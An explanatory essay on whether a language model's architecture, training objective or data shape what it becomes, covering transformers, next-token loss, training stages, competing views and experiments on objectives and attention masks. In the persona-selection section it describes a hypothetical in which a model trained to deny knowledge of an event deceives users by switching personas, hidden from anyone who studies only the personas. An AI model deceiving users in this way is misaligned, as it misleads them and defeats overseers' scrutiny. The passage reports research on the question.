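# Do training objectives and data, rather than architecture, determine what language models become?

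## Architecture, objective and data: what each one is

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. The builders of a model choose a design for the network (the architecture), a number for training to lower or raise (the training objective), and material to train on (the data). Researchers disagree about how much each choice affects the finished model. One influential view is that the objective and the data determine nearly everything about it, and that the architecture affects little beyond how much computation training takes. Testing that view takes some care because every training run combines all three choices, and people often credit one with the effects of another.

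### Tokens, weights and the transformer

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers derive the set of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, from a body of text before training and then leave it fixed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, documents six openly released models. Five have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, while the smallest model has 64,256 and so needs more tokens for the same text.

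The network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion of them. Almost all current language models are transformers or close relatives. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture for machine translation. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the transformer's steps as equations. In outline, the steps are as follows.

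The network first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In the largest K2-Horizon model that list has 6,144 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 61 in the same model. Inside a layer, attention allows each position to gather information from the positions before it. For position t and an earlier position r, the layer multiplies the two vectors h_t and h_r by learned matrices M and N and takes the inner product of the results, which serves as a relevance score:

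a(t, r) = ⟨M h_t, N h_r⟩

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The layer multiplies the vector at each position that t can draw on by another learned matrix, weights the results by their shares, and gives position t the sum. In "she dropped the vase and it broke", the position of "it" might give a large share to "vase". A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the next layer begins. After the last layer, one more matrix produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities.

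The architecture fixes a family of functions, one for each possible setting of the weights, and training picks one of them. The architecture alone therefore doesn't specify what the model will write. *Man, Machine, and Mathematics* (2026) formally defines an architecture as a map from M real-valued parameters to models, and calls the set of all models the map can produce its model set. A thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), describes the dataset as the partial information available about the function one is looking for, and the loss as a measure of how close a candidate comes to it.

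Many settings of the weights can reach a similar loss, so the objective and the data alone do not determine which model training produces. The result also depends on the starting weights, the length of training and the optimizer, which is the rule that converts measured errors into changes to the weights. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the optimizer affects which functions an architecture can express in practice, and that this matters most for large pretrained models, whose design developers can no longer change. The paper describes its examples as closer to thought experiments than to a method, so they do not establish how large the effect is in a large language model.

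### The next-token loss

The standard objective of pretraining, the first and broadest stage, is next-token prediction. For a text with tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

where p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) is the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next, given all the tokens before it. Take the sentence "The kettle boiled over" and suppose that each word is one token. The opening word has nothing before it, so the sum starts at "kettle". With made-up probabilities and natural logarithms:

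| Text so far | Token that follows | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The kettle | boiled | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The kettle boiled | over | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss is 6.21. It would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and it rises steeply as the probability of a correct token approaches zero.

Training lowers the loss through many small changes to the weights. Each step computes, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient, and the optimizer moves all the weights a small amount in the opposite direction. If one step raises the probability of "over" from 0.50 to 0.60, the loss falls to 6.03. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 such steps in pretraining, each on about 34 million tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because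 the text already contains the token the model is trained to predict.

The same sentence shows the difference between objective and data. If the text ended in "dry" instead, training would use the same formula to raise the probability of "dry", so only the data would have changed. If training hid "boiled" and penalized the model for failing to restore it from the words on both sides, the objective would change but the data would not. Another objective would have no target word and would score whole sentences that the model generates.

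### The stages of a training run

Current models go through several rounds of training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the process as a sequence of phases, each of them a pair of a dataset and an objective, in which every phase starts from the weights that the previous one left. The architecture usually stays as it was, apart from adjustments for longer inputs. The largest K2-Horizon model went through these stages:

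1. Pretraining applied the next-token loss to 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and took up most of the computation.
2. Mid-training continued with the same loss on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material, including records of models acting with tools, while the maximum input grew from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.
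3. Reinforcement learning trained five separate specialists (in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions with abstention) by making attempts that a verifier scored as successful more probable.
4. Weight merging combined the five specialists into one model within minutes and kept most of what each had gained.
5. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, closed gaps that remained in the merged model, such as unfamiliar formats for agent software.

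A base model is one that has been through pretraining, with or without mid-training. The stages from reinforcement learning onwards are post-training. The order of stages varies between training recipes. In OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning came first and reinforcement learning last, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject. The reward came from a learned model of human preference, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use where correctness matters, as in mathematics and code.

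The stages above differ in two ways from the common picture of a machine that predicts internet text. The first is that some of the training data isn't internet text. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, generated by the developers' own pipelines, but the loss on those tokens is still the ordinary next-token loss. Supervised fine-tuning is another example, although people often group it with reinforcement learning because both come late in training. Lambert writes the fine-tuning loss as the same sum of log probabilities, taken over the tokens of a demonstration answer.

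The other departure is to replace next-token prediction itself, as reinforcement learning does. It maximizes the expected reward for a whole response, and RLHF subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Reinforcement learning also changes the data, because the model trains on its own attempts. A developer can change the objective alone by training a model to fill in blanked-out words on ordinary web pages. So evidence that synthetic text improves a model is not evidence about the effect of replacing next-token prediction, and a gain from reinforcement learning could come from the new objective, the new data or both.

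### Three meanings of "next-token predictor"

People who call a language model a next-token predictor may be describing its output, its pretraining objective, or the computation inside it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes the output from the objective. When a model generates text, it samples a token, appends it, and continues from its own output, including any mistakes. During training, it always receives the preceding tokens from the original text, even when it would have predicted different ones.

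If a developer takes a base model and trains it further by reinforcement learning, the objective is no longer next-token prediction. The form of the output is the same as before: one probability distribution over the vocabulary, one token at a time. The computation inside may shift a great deal or hardly at all, and only experiments can tell, because swapping the loss does not alter it by definition. (Diffusion language models are an exception as to form. Their training objective is to restore masked tokens at any position, and they generate text by filling in masks over several steps.)

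*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) grants that the label is right at the level of mechanism, since current models predict the next token from the earlier ones and their training minimises cross-entropy, the technical name for next-token loss. This conflates the models' output with their training objective. The largest K2-Horizon model does output next-token predictions, but its training also included reinforcement learning, which the description in terms of cross-entropy leaves out.

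The same paper argues more convincingly that once software lets a model's output trigger actions and feeds the results back in, predicting tokens can amount to choosing what to do. GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model to the web interfaces of a US biotechnology database, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. An output format therefore puts no obvious limit on what a system can do. The example also shows that comparisons between models have to keep the tools equal.

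Most of the argument is about what happens inside the network. A blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that calling a system a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is still doing arithmetic. That is only an analogy, but the post also reports a finding by researchers at Anthropic, who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is itself a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. They found that the network represents quantities such as the running character count along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and that it compares quantities by rotating those curves. The loss formula does not specify helices. The result concerns one narrow task and does not establish that the rest of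 the network's computation should be called thought, but it does show that a simple objective does not imply a simple mechanism.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by philosophical argument. It argues that anyone who wants to reduce these systems to their lowest level should call them number crunchers. If that goes too far, it is because the token-level objective gives us a reason to describe them at a higher level, as token predictors. For similar reasons, the paper contends, calling them "just" next-token predictors also goes too far. This argument counts against the word "just" but doesn't settle which higher-level description is correct.

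### What independence could mean

A claim that architecture does or does not matter should specify which result it concerns. What a model becomes includes its abilities (which problems it can solve), its behaviour (what it does when given a prompt) and its internal representations (how the vectors inside it encode things). Models can be alike in one of these and differ in another. Lambert gives two models the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which its developers made by post-training that base model, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops. The two models share an architecture and can both supply the fact, but they behave differently.

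"The architecture is independent of the objective" can mean three different things. The weakest claim, compatibility, is that the same network can be trained on any loss, and this is close to true. Vaswani and colleagues' design worked for both translation and parsing English sentences. *UL2* (2022), which warns against conflating architecture with pretraining objective, applied one objective to two arrangements of the transformer. However, some objectives restrict the network. Next-token training needs a causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones, because otherwise the network could copy the answer. A network that keeps the mask can't use the words to the right of a blank when filling it in.

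Irrelevance is a much stronger claim than compatibility, because it means that changing one choice leaves the result the same. The two UL2 versions were both compatible with the same objective but scored differently, although the arrangement alone may not explain the gap, since one version had twice as many parameters (335 million against 167 million). *K2-Horizon* offers a closer comparison, between two transformers trained on the same data. One uses all of its roughly 32 billion core weights for every token, and the other uses only about 4.7 billion. The sparser model trailed by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard benchmarks. That change of design was therefore nearly irrelevant to those abilities, but the comparison does not test a network without attention.

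The remaining claim is additivity, which means that each choice has its own effect and the effects add. Suppose a new architecture raises a score of 50 by 4 points and new data raise it by 10. If the effects add, the two together give 64. If they give 75 instead, 11 points of the gain come from the combination, and there is no correct way to divide the whole gain between architecture and data. This might happen if, for instance, long documents help only a network that can carry information across them. Whether effects add also depends on the scale of measurement. If two changes each cut the loss by 10 per cent, whichever is made first, together they cut it by 19 per cent, so their effects add on the logarithm of the loss but not on the loss itself.

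## Four views of what shapes a language model

### Data decides

James Betker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, defends nearly the strongest form of the view that architecture is irrelevant. He claims that a model's dataset alone determines its behaviour. Betker had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI when he wrote the post, and he was struck by how alike the results were. He writes that, given the same data, almost any model "with enough weights and training time" ends up at the same point. On his account, architecture, optimizer and the other settings are only ways of delivering computation to approximating the dataset. He concludes that a name such as ChatGPT or Claude refers to a dataset rather than a set of weights.

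His examples come from image generation. Large networks built from convolutions, which process an image one small neighbourhood at a time, produced the same images as transformers. Generating an image piece by piece gave the same results as diffusion, which starts from noise and gradually removes it. The post contains no measurements, so it counts as testimony from an experienced practitioner, mostly about image generation.

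The next-token loss does give a mathematical reason to expect something similar in text. Let p be the frequencies with which each token follows a given context in the data, and q the model's probabilities. The average loss in that context is

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can lower it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. Every network that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore gives the same probabilities, whatever its design.

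A lot depends on Betker's condition that the network has enough weights to represent p and enough training to learn it. An architecture that needs a tenth of the computation to get there makes training much less expensive. The formula also covers only contexts that occur in the data. Many of the prompts that people type into a chatbot are new, so two networks with the same training loss may answer them differently. Betker's claim requires them to agree on new prompts too, and only experiments can show whether they do.

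Jack Morris's essay *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025), which Freethink reprinted, applies the idea to the history of the field. Morris counts four breakthroughs and pairs each with a data source that nobody had used at scale before.

| Breakthrough | New source of data | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (2012) | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images | Supervised |
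| Transformer language models (2017–18) | The text of the web | Supervised |
| RLHF (2022) | Human judgements of which text is good | Reinforcement learning |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers | Reinforcement learning |

Morris argues that the techniques were old. He traces the next-token loss to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and the reinforcement learning methods to 1992. He thinks some other network might have learned from the web if nobody had invented the transformer. As evidence, he cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a relative of the recurrent network, until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He expects the next breakthrough to come from another untapped source of data and suggests video and robots as candidates, though he finds it hard to say which source it will be.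 Beren Millidge has made a related argument about how much of the field's progress came from data.

The state-space result supports Morris's view of what is attainable. But the researchers tried hundreds of modifications before they matched the transformer, so the result hardly shows that any design would have worked. The table also poses a difficulty for Morris. Human judgements and verifiers came into use together with a new objective, because a compiler, for example, returns a pass-or-fail result rather than text to imitate. We therefore can't use the historical record to separate the effect of the new data from the effect of the new objective.

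### The objective decides

A small calculation shows what Betker's "nothing else" leaves out. Suppose that in the data "The kettle boiled" continues with "over" 70 per cent of the time and with "dry" 30 per cent of the time. Let q now stand for the probability that the model gives to "over". The average next-token loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7. Now replace the loss with a reward of 1 whenever the word that the model samples matches the text. The average reward is

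0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 1. One model reproduces the variety in the data and the other always writes "over", although the network and the data are the same.

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus based an account of language models on this feature of prediction. A simulator, in janus's sense, is a model trained with a predictive loss on unlabelled data. The definition doesn't specify an architecture, and the data can be text, code, pixels or game states. Because the loss compares each prediction with what came next, it favours realism over truth. If a text contains a confused person's answer to a question, the loss is lowest for a model that predicts the confused answer. Pretraining also never samples the model's own output or evaluates its consequences, so nothing in the loss pushes the model to steer events towards a goal.

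janus therefore separates the model from the characters in the text it generates. A good predictor can continue a villain's speech as readily as a speech by the villain's opponent, and training gives it no reason to prefer either. Someone who asks whether the model is honest, or what it wants, is on this account asking about whichever character the prompt has set up. Reinforcement learning evaluates what the model does, so janus expects it to produce agents by default.

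In janus's account, the objective makes the model a simulator, and the training text supplies the people, facts and habits that it simulates. janus also raises the possibility that several underlying rules fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. Betker's argument also leaves open which of these rules a model learns, and choosing a predictive loss does not settle it.

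In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) also treat the objective as decisive, but they think imitating people is the wrong objective for going beyond human abilities. David Silver was a key developer of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't exceed them in important areas, because new theorems and technologies are not in the existing data.

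They want a reward that measures consequences instead. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is making what they call a prejudgement. Someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was good supplies a grounded reward. RLHF relies on prejudgement, so, they argue, a model trained that way cannot discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that another program can check. It began with about 100,000 human proofs, and its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the checker. It became the first program to win a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence for learning from consequences when a program can check whether each attempt is correct. For goals that are harder to check, Silver and Sutton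 propose rewards that users adjust. A person who wants to get fitter might have a reward computed from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The essay reports no experiment with such a reward.

Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for their programme, so the programme does not depend on a new architecture. How their position relates to the data view is less clear, because they call experience "a new source of data". Both have kept to this position. Sutton presented it again in a talk that the Canadian institute Amii published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Physics World reports that Silver said at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that giving a system the knowledge humans already have leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

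### Architecture sets limits

Training cannot find a function that the architecture cannot express, however much data it uses. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces each token. The largest K2-Horizon model applies the same 61 layers to easy and hard questions. Some problems need more steps as they get longer, and formal results identify problems that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fixed-depth transformer can solve at every length if it has to answer immediately. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was then at Meta, presented a similar criticism in a lecture at Harvard. His slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), attribute "weak representational power" to the constant number of steps.

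This limit applies to a single token. A model that writes out its working runs through its layers again for each token and can use what it has already written. After 1,000 tokens of working, the largest K2-Horizon model has applied about 61,000 layers in sequence. Silver and Sutton observe that a model which appends tokens to its own context can in principle execute any algorithm. Whether it does so usefully depends on whether its training objectives and data have taught it to write useful working. The architecture still limits what the model can compute in one pass and how much text it can use at once.

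### LeCun's error argument

LeCun's best-known objection concerns generating text one token at a time. Let e be the probability that a newly generated token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same for every token and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 1 per cent per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens, or a few paragraphs, is correct about 0.7 per cent of the time (0.99^500). Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent raises the figure for 500 tokens to 61 per cent, but an answer of 5,000 tokens is still correct only about 0.7 per cent of the time. In his slides, LeCun calls these models "doomed" and says the flaw can't be fixed without a major redesign. His argument doesn't involve attention, and it would apply equally to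 a recurrent network that generated text in the same way.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that e is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Suppose 1 per cent of all tokens are wrong in a set of 500-token answers. If the errors fall independently, 0.7 per cent of the answers are flawless. If they all fall in one answer out of twenty, where a fifth of the tokens are wrong, 95 per cent are flawless. We can therefore infer very little about long answers from the error rate per token unless we also know how errors cluster.

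Dependence between errors can also make things worse. Earlier mistakes stay in the context, where they can make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this with the formula

q_t ≈ q̄(1 + c)^(t−1)

where q_t is the probability of failure at step t, q̄ is that probability when everything before the step is correct, and c is the strength of the effect of earlier errors. With made-up values of 0.1 per cent for q̄ and 1 per cent for c, the probability of failure reaches about 14 per cent by step 500. The paper does not fit the formula to any data, so it describes how errors could snowball without showing that they do.

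The assumption about recovery matters most. Let r be the probability, at each token, that an answer which has gone wrong returns to a correct course. In the simplest version of the model that Miranda proposes as an alternative, the probability of being on course after n tokens is

r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − e − r)^n

When r = 0, this reduces to LeCun's formula. With e at 1 per cent and r at 10 per cent, it levels off at about 91 per cent as the answer gets longer. Miranda suggests fitting both formulas to systems that work with an automatic checker, but reports no results yet.

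A language model cannot delete what it has written, so it can only correct an error in later text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which explains the behaviour of language models by the task they are trained to do, illustrates this with a puzzle. A pen and a pencil together cost $2.50, the pen costs $2 less than the pencil, and the model must give the price of the pen before any explanation. A model that first answers 50 cents can still work out the correct price, 25 cents, in its explanation and say that the first answer was wrong. This is enough for a reasoning trace that ends in a final answer, but not for a document in which every sentence has to be right. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats the inability to roll back early errors as a real weakness and proposes a mechanism for correcting segments of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026)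 analyses how quickly correctness falls with length, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an error, so its results cannot settle whether models recover.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, go after the constant error rate. They cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend appreciably on distant context, and they argue that mistakes on these key tokens are the damaging ones. With k key tokens, the probability of a correct answer becomes

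(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all the others. Unevenness does not help by itself, though. A 500-token answer at 1 per cent contains five errors on average. If these all fall on 45 key tokens, each key token has an error rate of 11 per cent, and the chance of a flawless answer is 0.5 per cent, slightly worse than before. The improvement depends on a further hypothesis, that the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text while the other tokens become almost free of error. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has yet measured these quantities together on one benchmark.

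LeCun has an answer to some of this. If e means the chance of leaving the set of correct answers for good, recovery is impossible by definition. The formula then becomes exact once each position has its own risk, given that the answer is still correct at that point:

P(correct) = (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_n)

But this product need not approach zero. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every 100 tokens, about 24 per cent of answers stay correct however long they get. The conclusion that these models are doomed therefore depends on the empirical claim that the risk per token does not fall fast enough, and the slides give no measurements of that risk.

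LeCun's position has changed. The 2024 slides listed mathematics, planning and tool use among the things these models do badly. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable. Compounding errors should do the most damage in code and mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a long program or proof, so his current argument is better read as one about the physical world. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he still regards language models as a dead end. He left Meta to build world models, which predict the consequences of actions, at his startup AMI.

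LeCun favours the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable details. JEPA changes the objective as much as the network, because training measures the error between representations and needs extra terms to stop the network from giving every input the same representation. LeCun also wants different data. He estimates in his slides that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10^15 bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times the volume of text used to train a language model. So if a JEPA system trained on video succeeded where language models fail, that alone would not show that architecture made the difference.

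### Pretraining supplies a repertoire

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the behaviour of AI assistants largely by what models learn in pretraining. To predict novels, speeches and forum arguments well, a model has to represent the beliefs and aims of the people in them. Pretraining therefore gives the model many characters, which the paper calls personas. Post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, roughly within the range of personas the model can already produce. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including janus, and in effect extend the simulator account to post-training.

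In its strictest form, the idea treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking:

P(persona | answer) ∝ P(answer | persona) × P(persona)

Suppose a beginner asks a question, and a base model assigns a 60 per cent probability to a brusque expert answering and 40 per cent to a patient teacher. The teacher would answer step by step 80 per cent of the time and the expert 20 per cent. After one training example with a step-by-step answer, the probability of the teacher rises to 73 per cent, and after two, to 91 per cent. If patient teachers in the pretraining text also tend to admit their mistakes, the trained model will admit mistakes more often, although no example showed this. The effect of a training example therefore depends on which traits occur together in the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues consider this strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, and their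 own thesis allows post-training to change more than the weighting of personas.

Training might reuse an existing persona rather than build something new because such a persona already fits most of what training asks for. Nearly all post-training for assistants consists of dialogues in which a knowledgeable and decent person could have given the desired answer. Marks and colleagues also suspect that deep learning tends to adapt existing machinery, much as evolution adapted one pattern of forelimb bones for many purposes. However, they note that networks starting from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, without human games. Those networks had no characters to reuse, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without an existing persona.

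Even a system with a full repertoire of personas could have aims that belong to none of them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character is dishonest, and someone who studied only the personas would miss the deception.

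The view may also become less accurate over time. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, warns that because pretraining teaches a model to simulate personas, longer and more intensive post-training could make models less persona-like. Developers increased post-training substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that the persona selection model predicted behaviour any worse by the end of that year. They offer this as an intuition, not a measurement. If its predictions do get worse, they expect this to happen when developers train systems for work with no human precedent, such as reading industrial sensors or running equipment in hundreds of factories. However, new pretraining text describes earlier chatbots, so the personas that models learn to simulate now include AI assistants.

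### Where the views part

The four views disagree on the questions below. Some entries are inferences from a view's main claim, because its holders don't address every question.

| Question | Data decides | The objective decides | Architecture sets limits | Pretraining supplies a repertoire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same transformer change if only the objective changes? | Little, if both objectives aim to match the data | A great deal | Yes, but limits on what it can compute remain | Little, if an existing persona still fits the new objective |
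| Does a new architecture change the result if the data stay the same? | Only the cost of getting there | Little | Yes, on tasks beyond the old network's limits | Little, if the new network learns the same personas |
| Where did past progress come from? | New sources of data | Prediction at scale, then rewards | Data and computation, up to a ceiling | Mostly pretraining |
| What does training on human preferences change? | It adds information about which answers people like | It replaces realism with approval, and the raters' judgement becomes the ceiling | Behaviour, but not the weaknesses of token-by-token generation | Which persona answers, and how that persona behaves |
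| Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks create new abilities? | Yes, where verifiers supply information that earlier data lacked | Yes, including strategies no human has written down | Only within what the network can compute | It mostly brings out existing ones, perhaps less so as training grows |

The data view and the objective view predict nearly the same outcome for reinforcement learning, because each training run both produces new text and rewards it. One way to distinguish them is to save the successful attempts from a run and train a fresh copy of the base model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. If the copy performs as well as the model trained with reinforcement learning, the text was enough to pass on the gain. If it performs worse, the reward contributed something that imitating the same text does not. Even if the two perform equally well, the gain is still partly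 due to the objective, because the reward shaped the model that wrote those attempts.

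## What changes when the same transformer is trained on a different objective

Besides text, developers have trained transformers on images cut into small patches and on records of games and robot control, producing systems that recognize objects or choose moves. These systems show that the architecture has many uses, but they differ from a chatbot in both data and objective, so we can't tell how much the change of objective contributed. Experiments that keep the text the same and change what the network has to predict are better evidence of its effect.

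### One sentence under four objectives

The table shows one training example for each of four objectives, all based on the sentence "The kettle boiled over last night". We again assume that each word is one token.

| Objective | What the network receives | What it has to predict | What each position may draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | The kettle boiled over last night | kettle, boiled, over, last, night | Itself and earlier positions |
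| Prefix | The kettle boiled, then over last night | over, last, night | Before the split, the whole prefix; after it, the prefix and everything up to itself |
| Masked | The kettle (blank) last night | boiled over | In the input, the whole input; in the output, the input and the output so far |
| Diffusion | The (blank) boiled (blank) last (blank) | kettle, over, night | All positions |

Next-token training always turns the sentence into the same five prediction problems. Prefix training splits each text at a random point, here after "boiled", and computes the loss only on the words that follow. Each position in the prefix can attend to the next word, so predicting that word would amount to copying it.

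The masked objective in the table is the version used to train T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020). It removes about 15 per cent of the tokens, replaces each run of missing tokens with a marker, and trains the network to write out the missing runs in order.

Diffusion training first draws a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1, then hides each token with probability r. The loss for one draw is

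L = −(1/r) Σ log p(x_i | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions i. Suppose that r is 0.5 and that the model gives "kettle", "over" and "night" probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The sum comes to 3.91, and dividing by 0.5 gives 7.82. The division compensates for the fact that a low rate leaves few tokens to predict. Because r is sometimes close to 1, the model also gets practice at predicting words with almost nothing to go on, which it needs in order to write a text that starts as nothing but blanks.

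Diffusion training hides different words the next time the sentence comes up. Any of the six words can be the one to predict, and each of the other five can be visible or hidden, so the sentence can yield 6 × 2^5 = 192 problems instead of five.

The objectives also differ in how much of a text the model is trained to predict at each pass. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained models on sequences of 626 tokens. The next-token loss covered all of them, the prefix loss covered half on average, and the masked loss about 18 per cent.

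### The attention mask

The last column of the table describes the attention mask, which sets the attention shares of some positions to zero (all later positions, if the mask is causal). The mask has no trained weights, so a developer can change it in a finished model without altering any parameters. But next-token training requires the causal mask, for the reason given earlier, so the choice of objective partly determines the design.

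Diffusion training doesn't require removing the causal mask, but with the mask in place the network can use only the words before a blank to fill it. With Raffel and colleagues' masked objective, the network produces the missing words after the whole input, so it can still use "last night" to predict them. Each input position, however, can't draw on the words to its right.

Raffel and colleagues' experiments allow a rough separation of the mask from the objective. They pretrained several models on web text and then fine-tuned each on separate tasks. Two of the designs had the same layers and the same number of parameters, and differed in whether positions within the input could draw on each other in both directions. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on SQuAD, a test of questions about a passage:

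| Attention over the input | Next-token or prefix objective | Masked objective |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 53.8 | 61.1 |
| Two-way | 76.9 | 78.9 |

The effects of mask and objective are not additive. Changing the mask raised the score by 23 points under one objective and 18 under the other, while changing the objective raised it by 7 points with the causal mask and 2 with the two-way mask. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the masked objective raised the score from 64.9 to 68.1 with two-way attention but lowered it from 56.5 to 55.0 with causal attention. Raffel and colleagues write that this kind of objective always gives better results, but the drop is probably not noise, because ten runs of their standard model had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on SuperGLUE.

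The separation is incomplete, because two-way attention also turned the next-token objective into the prefix objective, which trains on only part of each text.

### Rankings before and after fine-tuning

Raffel and colleagues' best model was an encoder-decoder, the form in which Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer. It has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the input with two-way attention, and the decoder generates the output with a causal mask and also attends to the encoder's vectors. A decoder-only model, the form behind most current chatbots, processes input and output in a single stack. An encoder-decoder with 12 layers in each stack has about twice the parameters of a 12-layer decoder-only model but needs about the same computation, since each token passes through only one stack.

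With the masked objective, the encoder-decoder scored 80.9 on SQuAD. A version that shared weights between the encoder and decoder had half as many parameters and scored 80.6, so parameter count does not explain the encoder-decoder's lead over the decoder-only models.

These scores come from models fine-tuned on one task at a time. Wang and colleagues asked which combination of architecture and objective works best when a model does a task from an instruction alone. They trained three designs from scratch on 168 billion tokens of web text: a causal decoder, a decoder with two-way attention over its input, and an encoder-decoder. They trained the causal decoder on either the next-token or the masked objective, and the other two on either the prefix or the masked objective, six combinations in all. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, but they took roughly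 the same compute to train.

Straight after pretraining, the causal decoder trained on next-token prediction scored highest, averaging 44.2 per cent on a broad set of tests where guessing gives 32.9. The two-way decoder scored 43.5 and the encoder-decoder 39.9, both trained with the prefix objective. On a second set of tests, all three scored close to guessing. Wang and colleagues left the models with masked training out of this round because such models need further training before they respond usefully to prompts. Many prompts in the broad set came from the developers of GPT-3, who had tuned them for a next-token model, and this may account for some of the causal decoder's lead.

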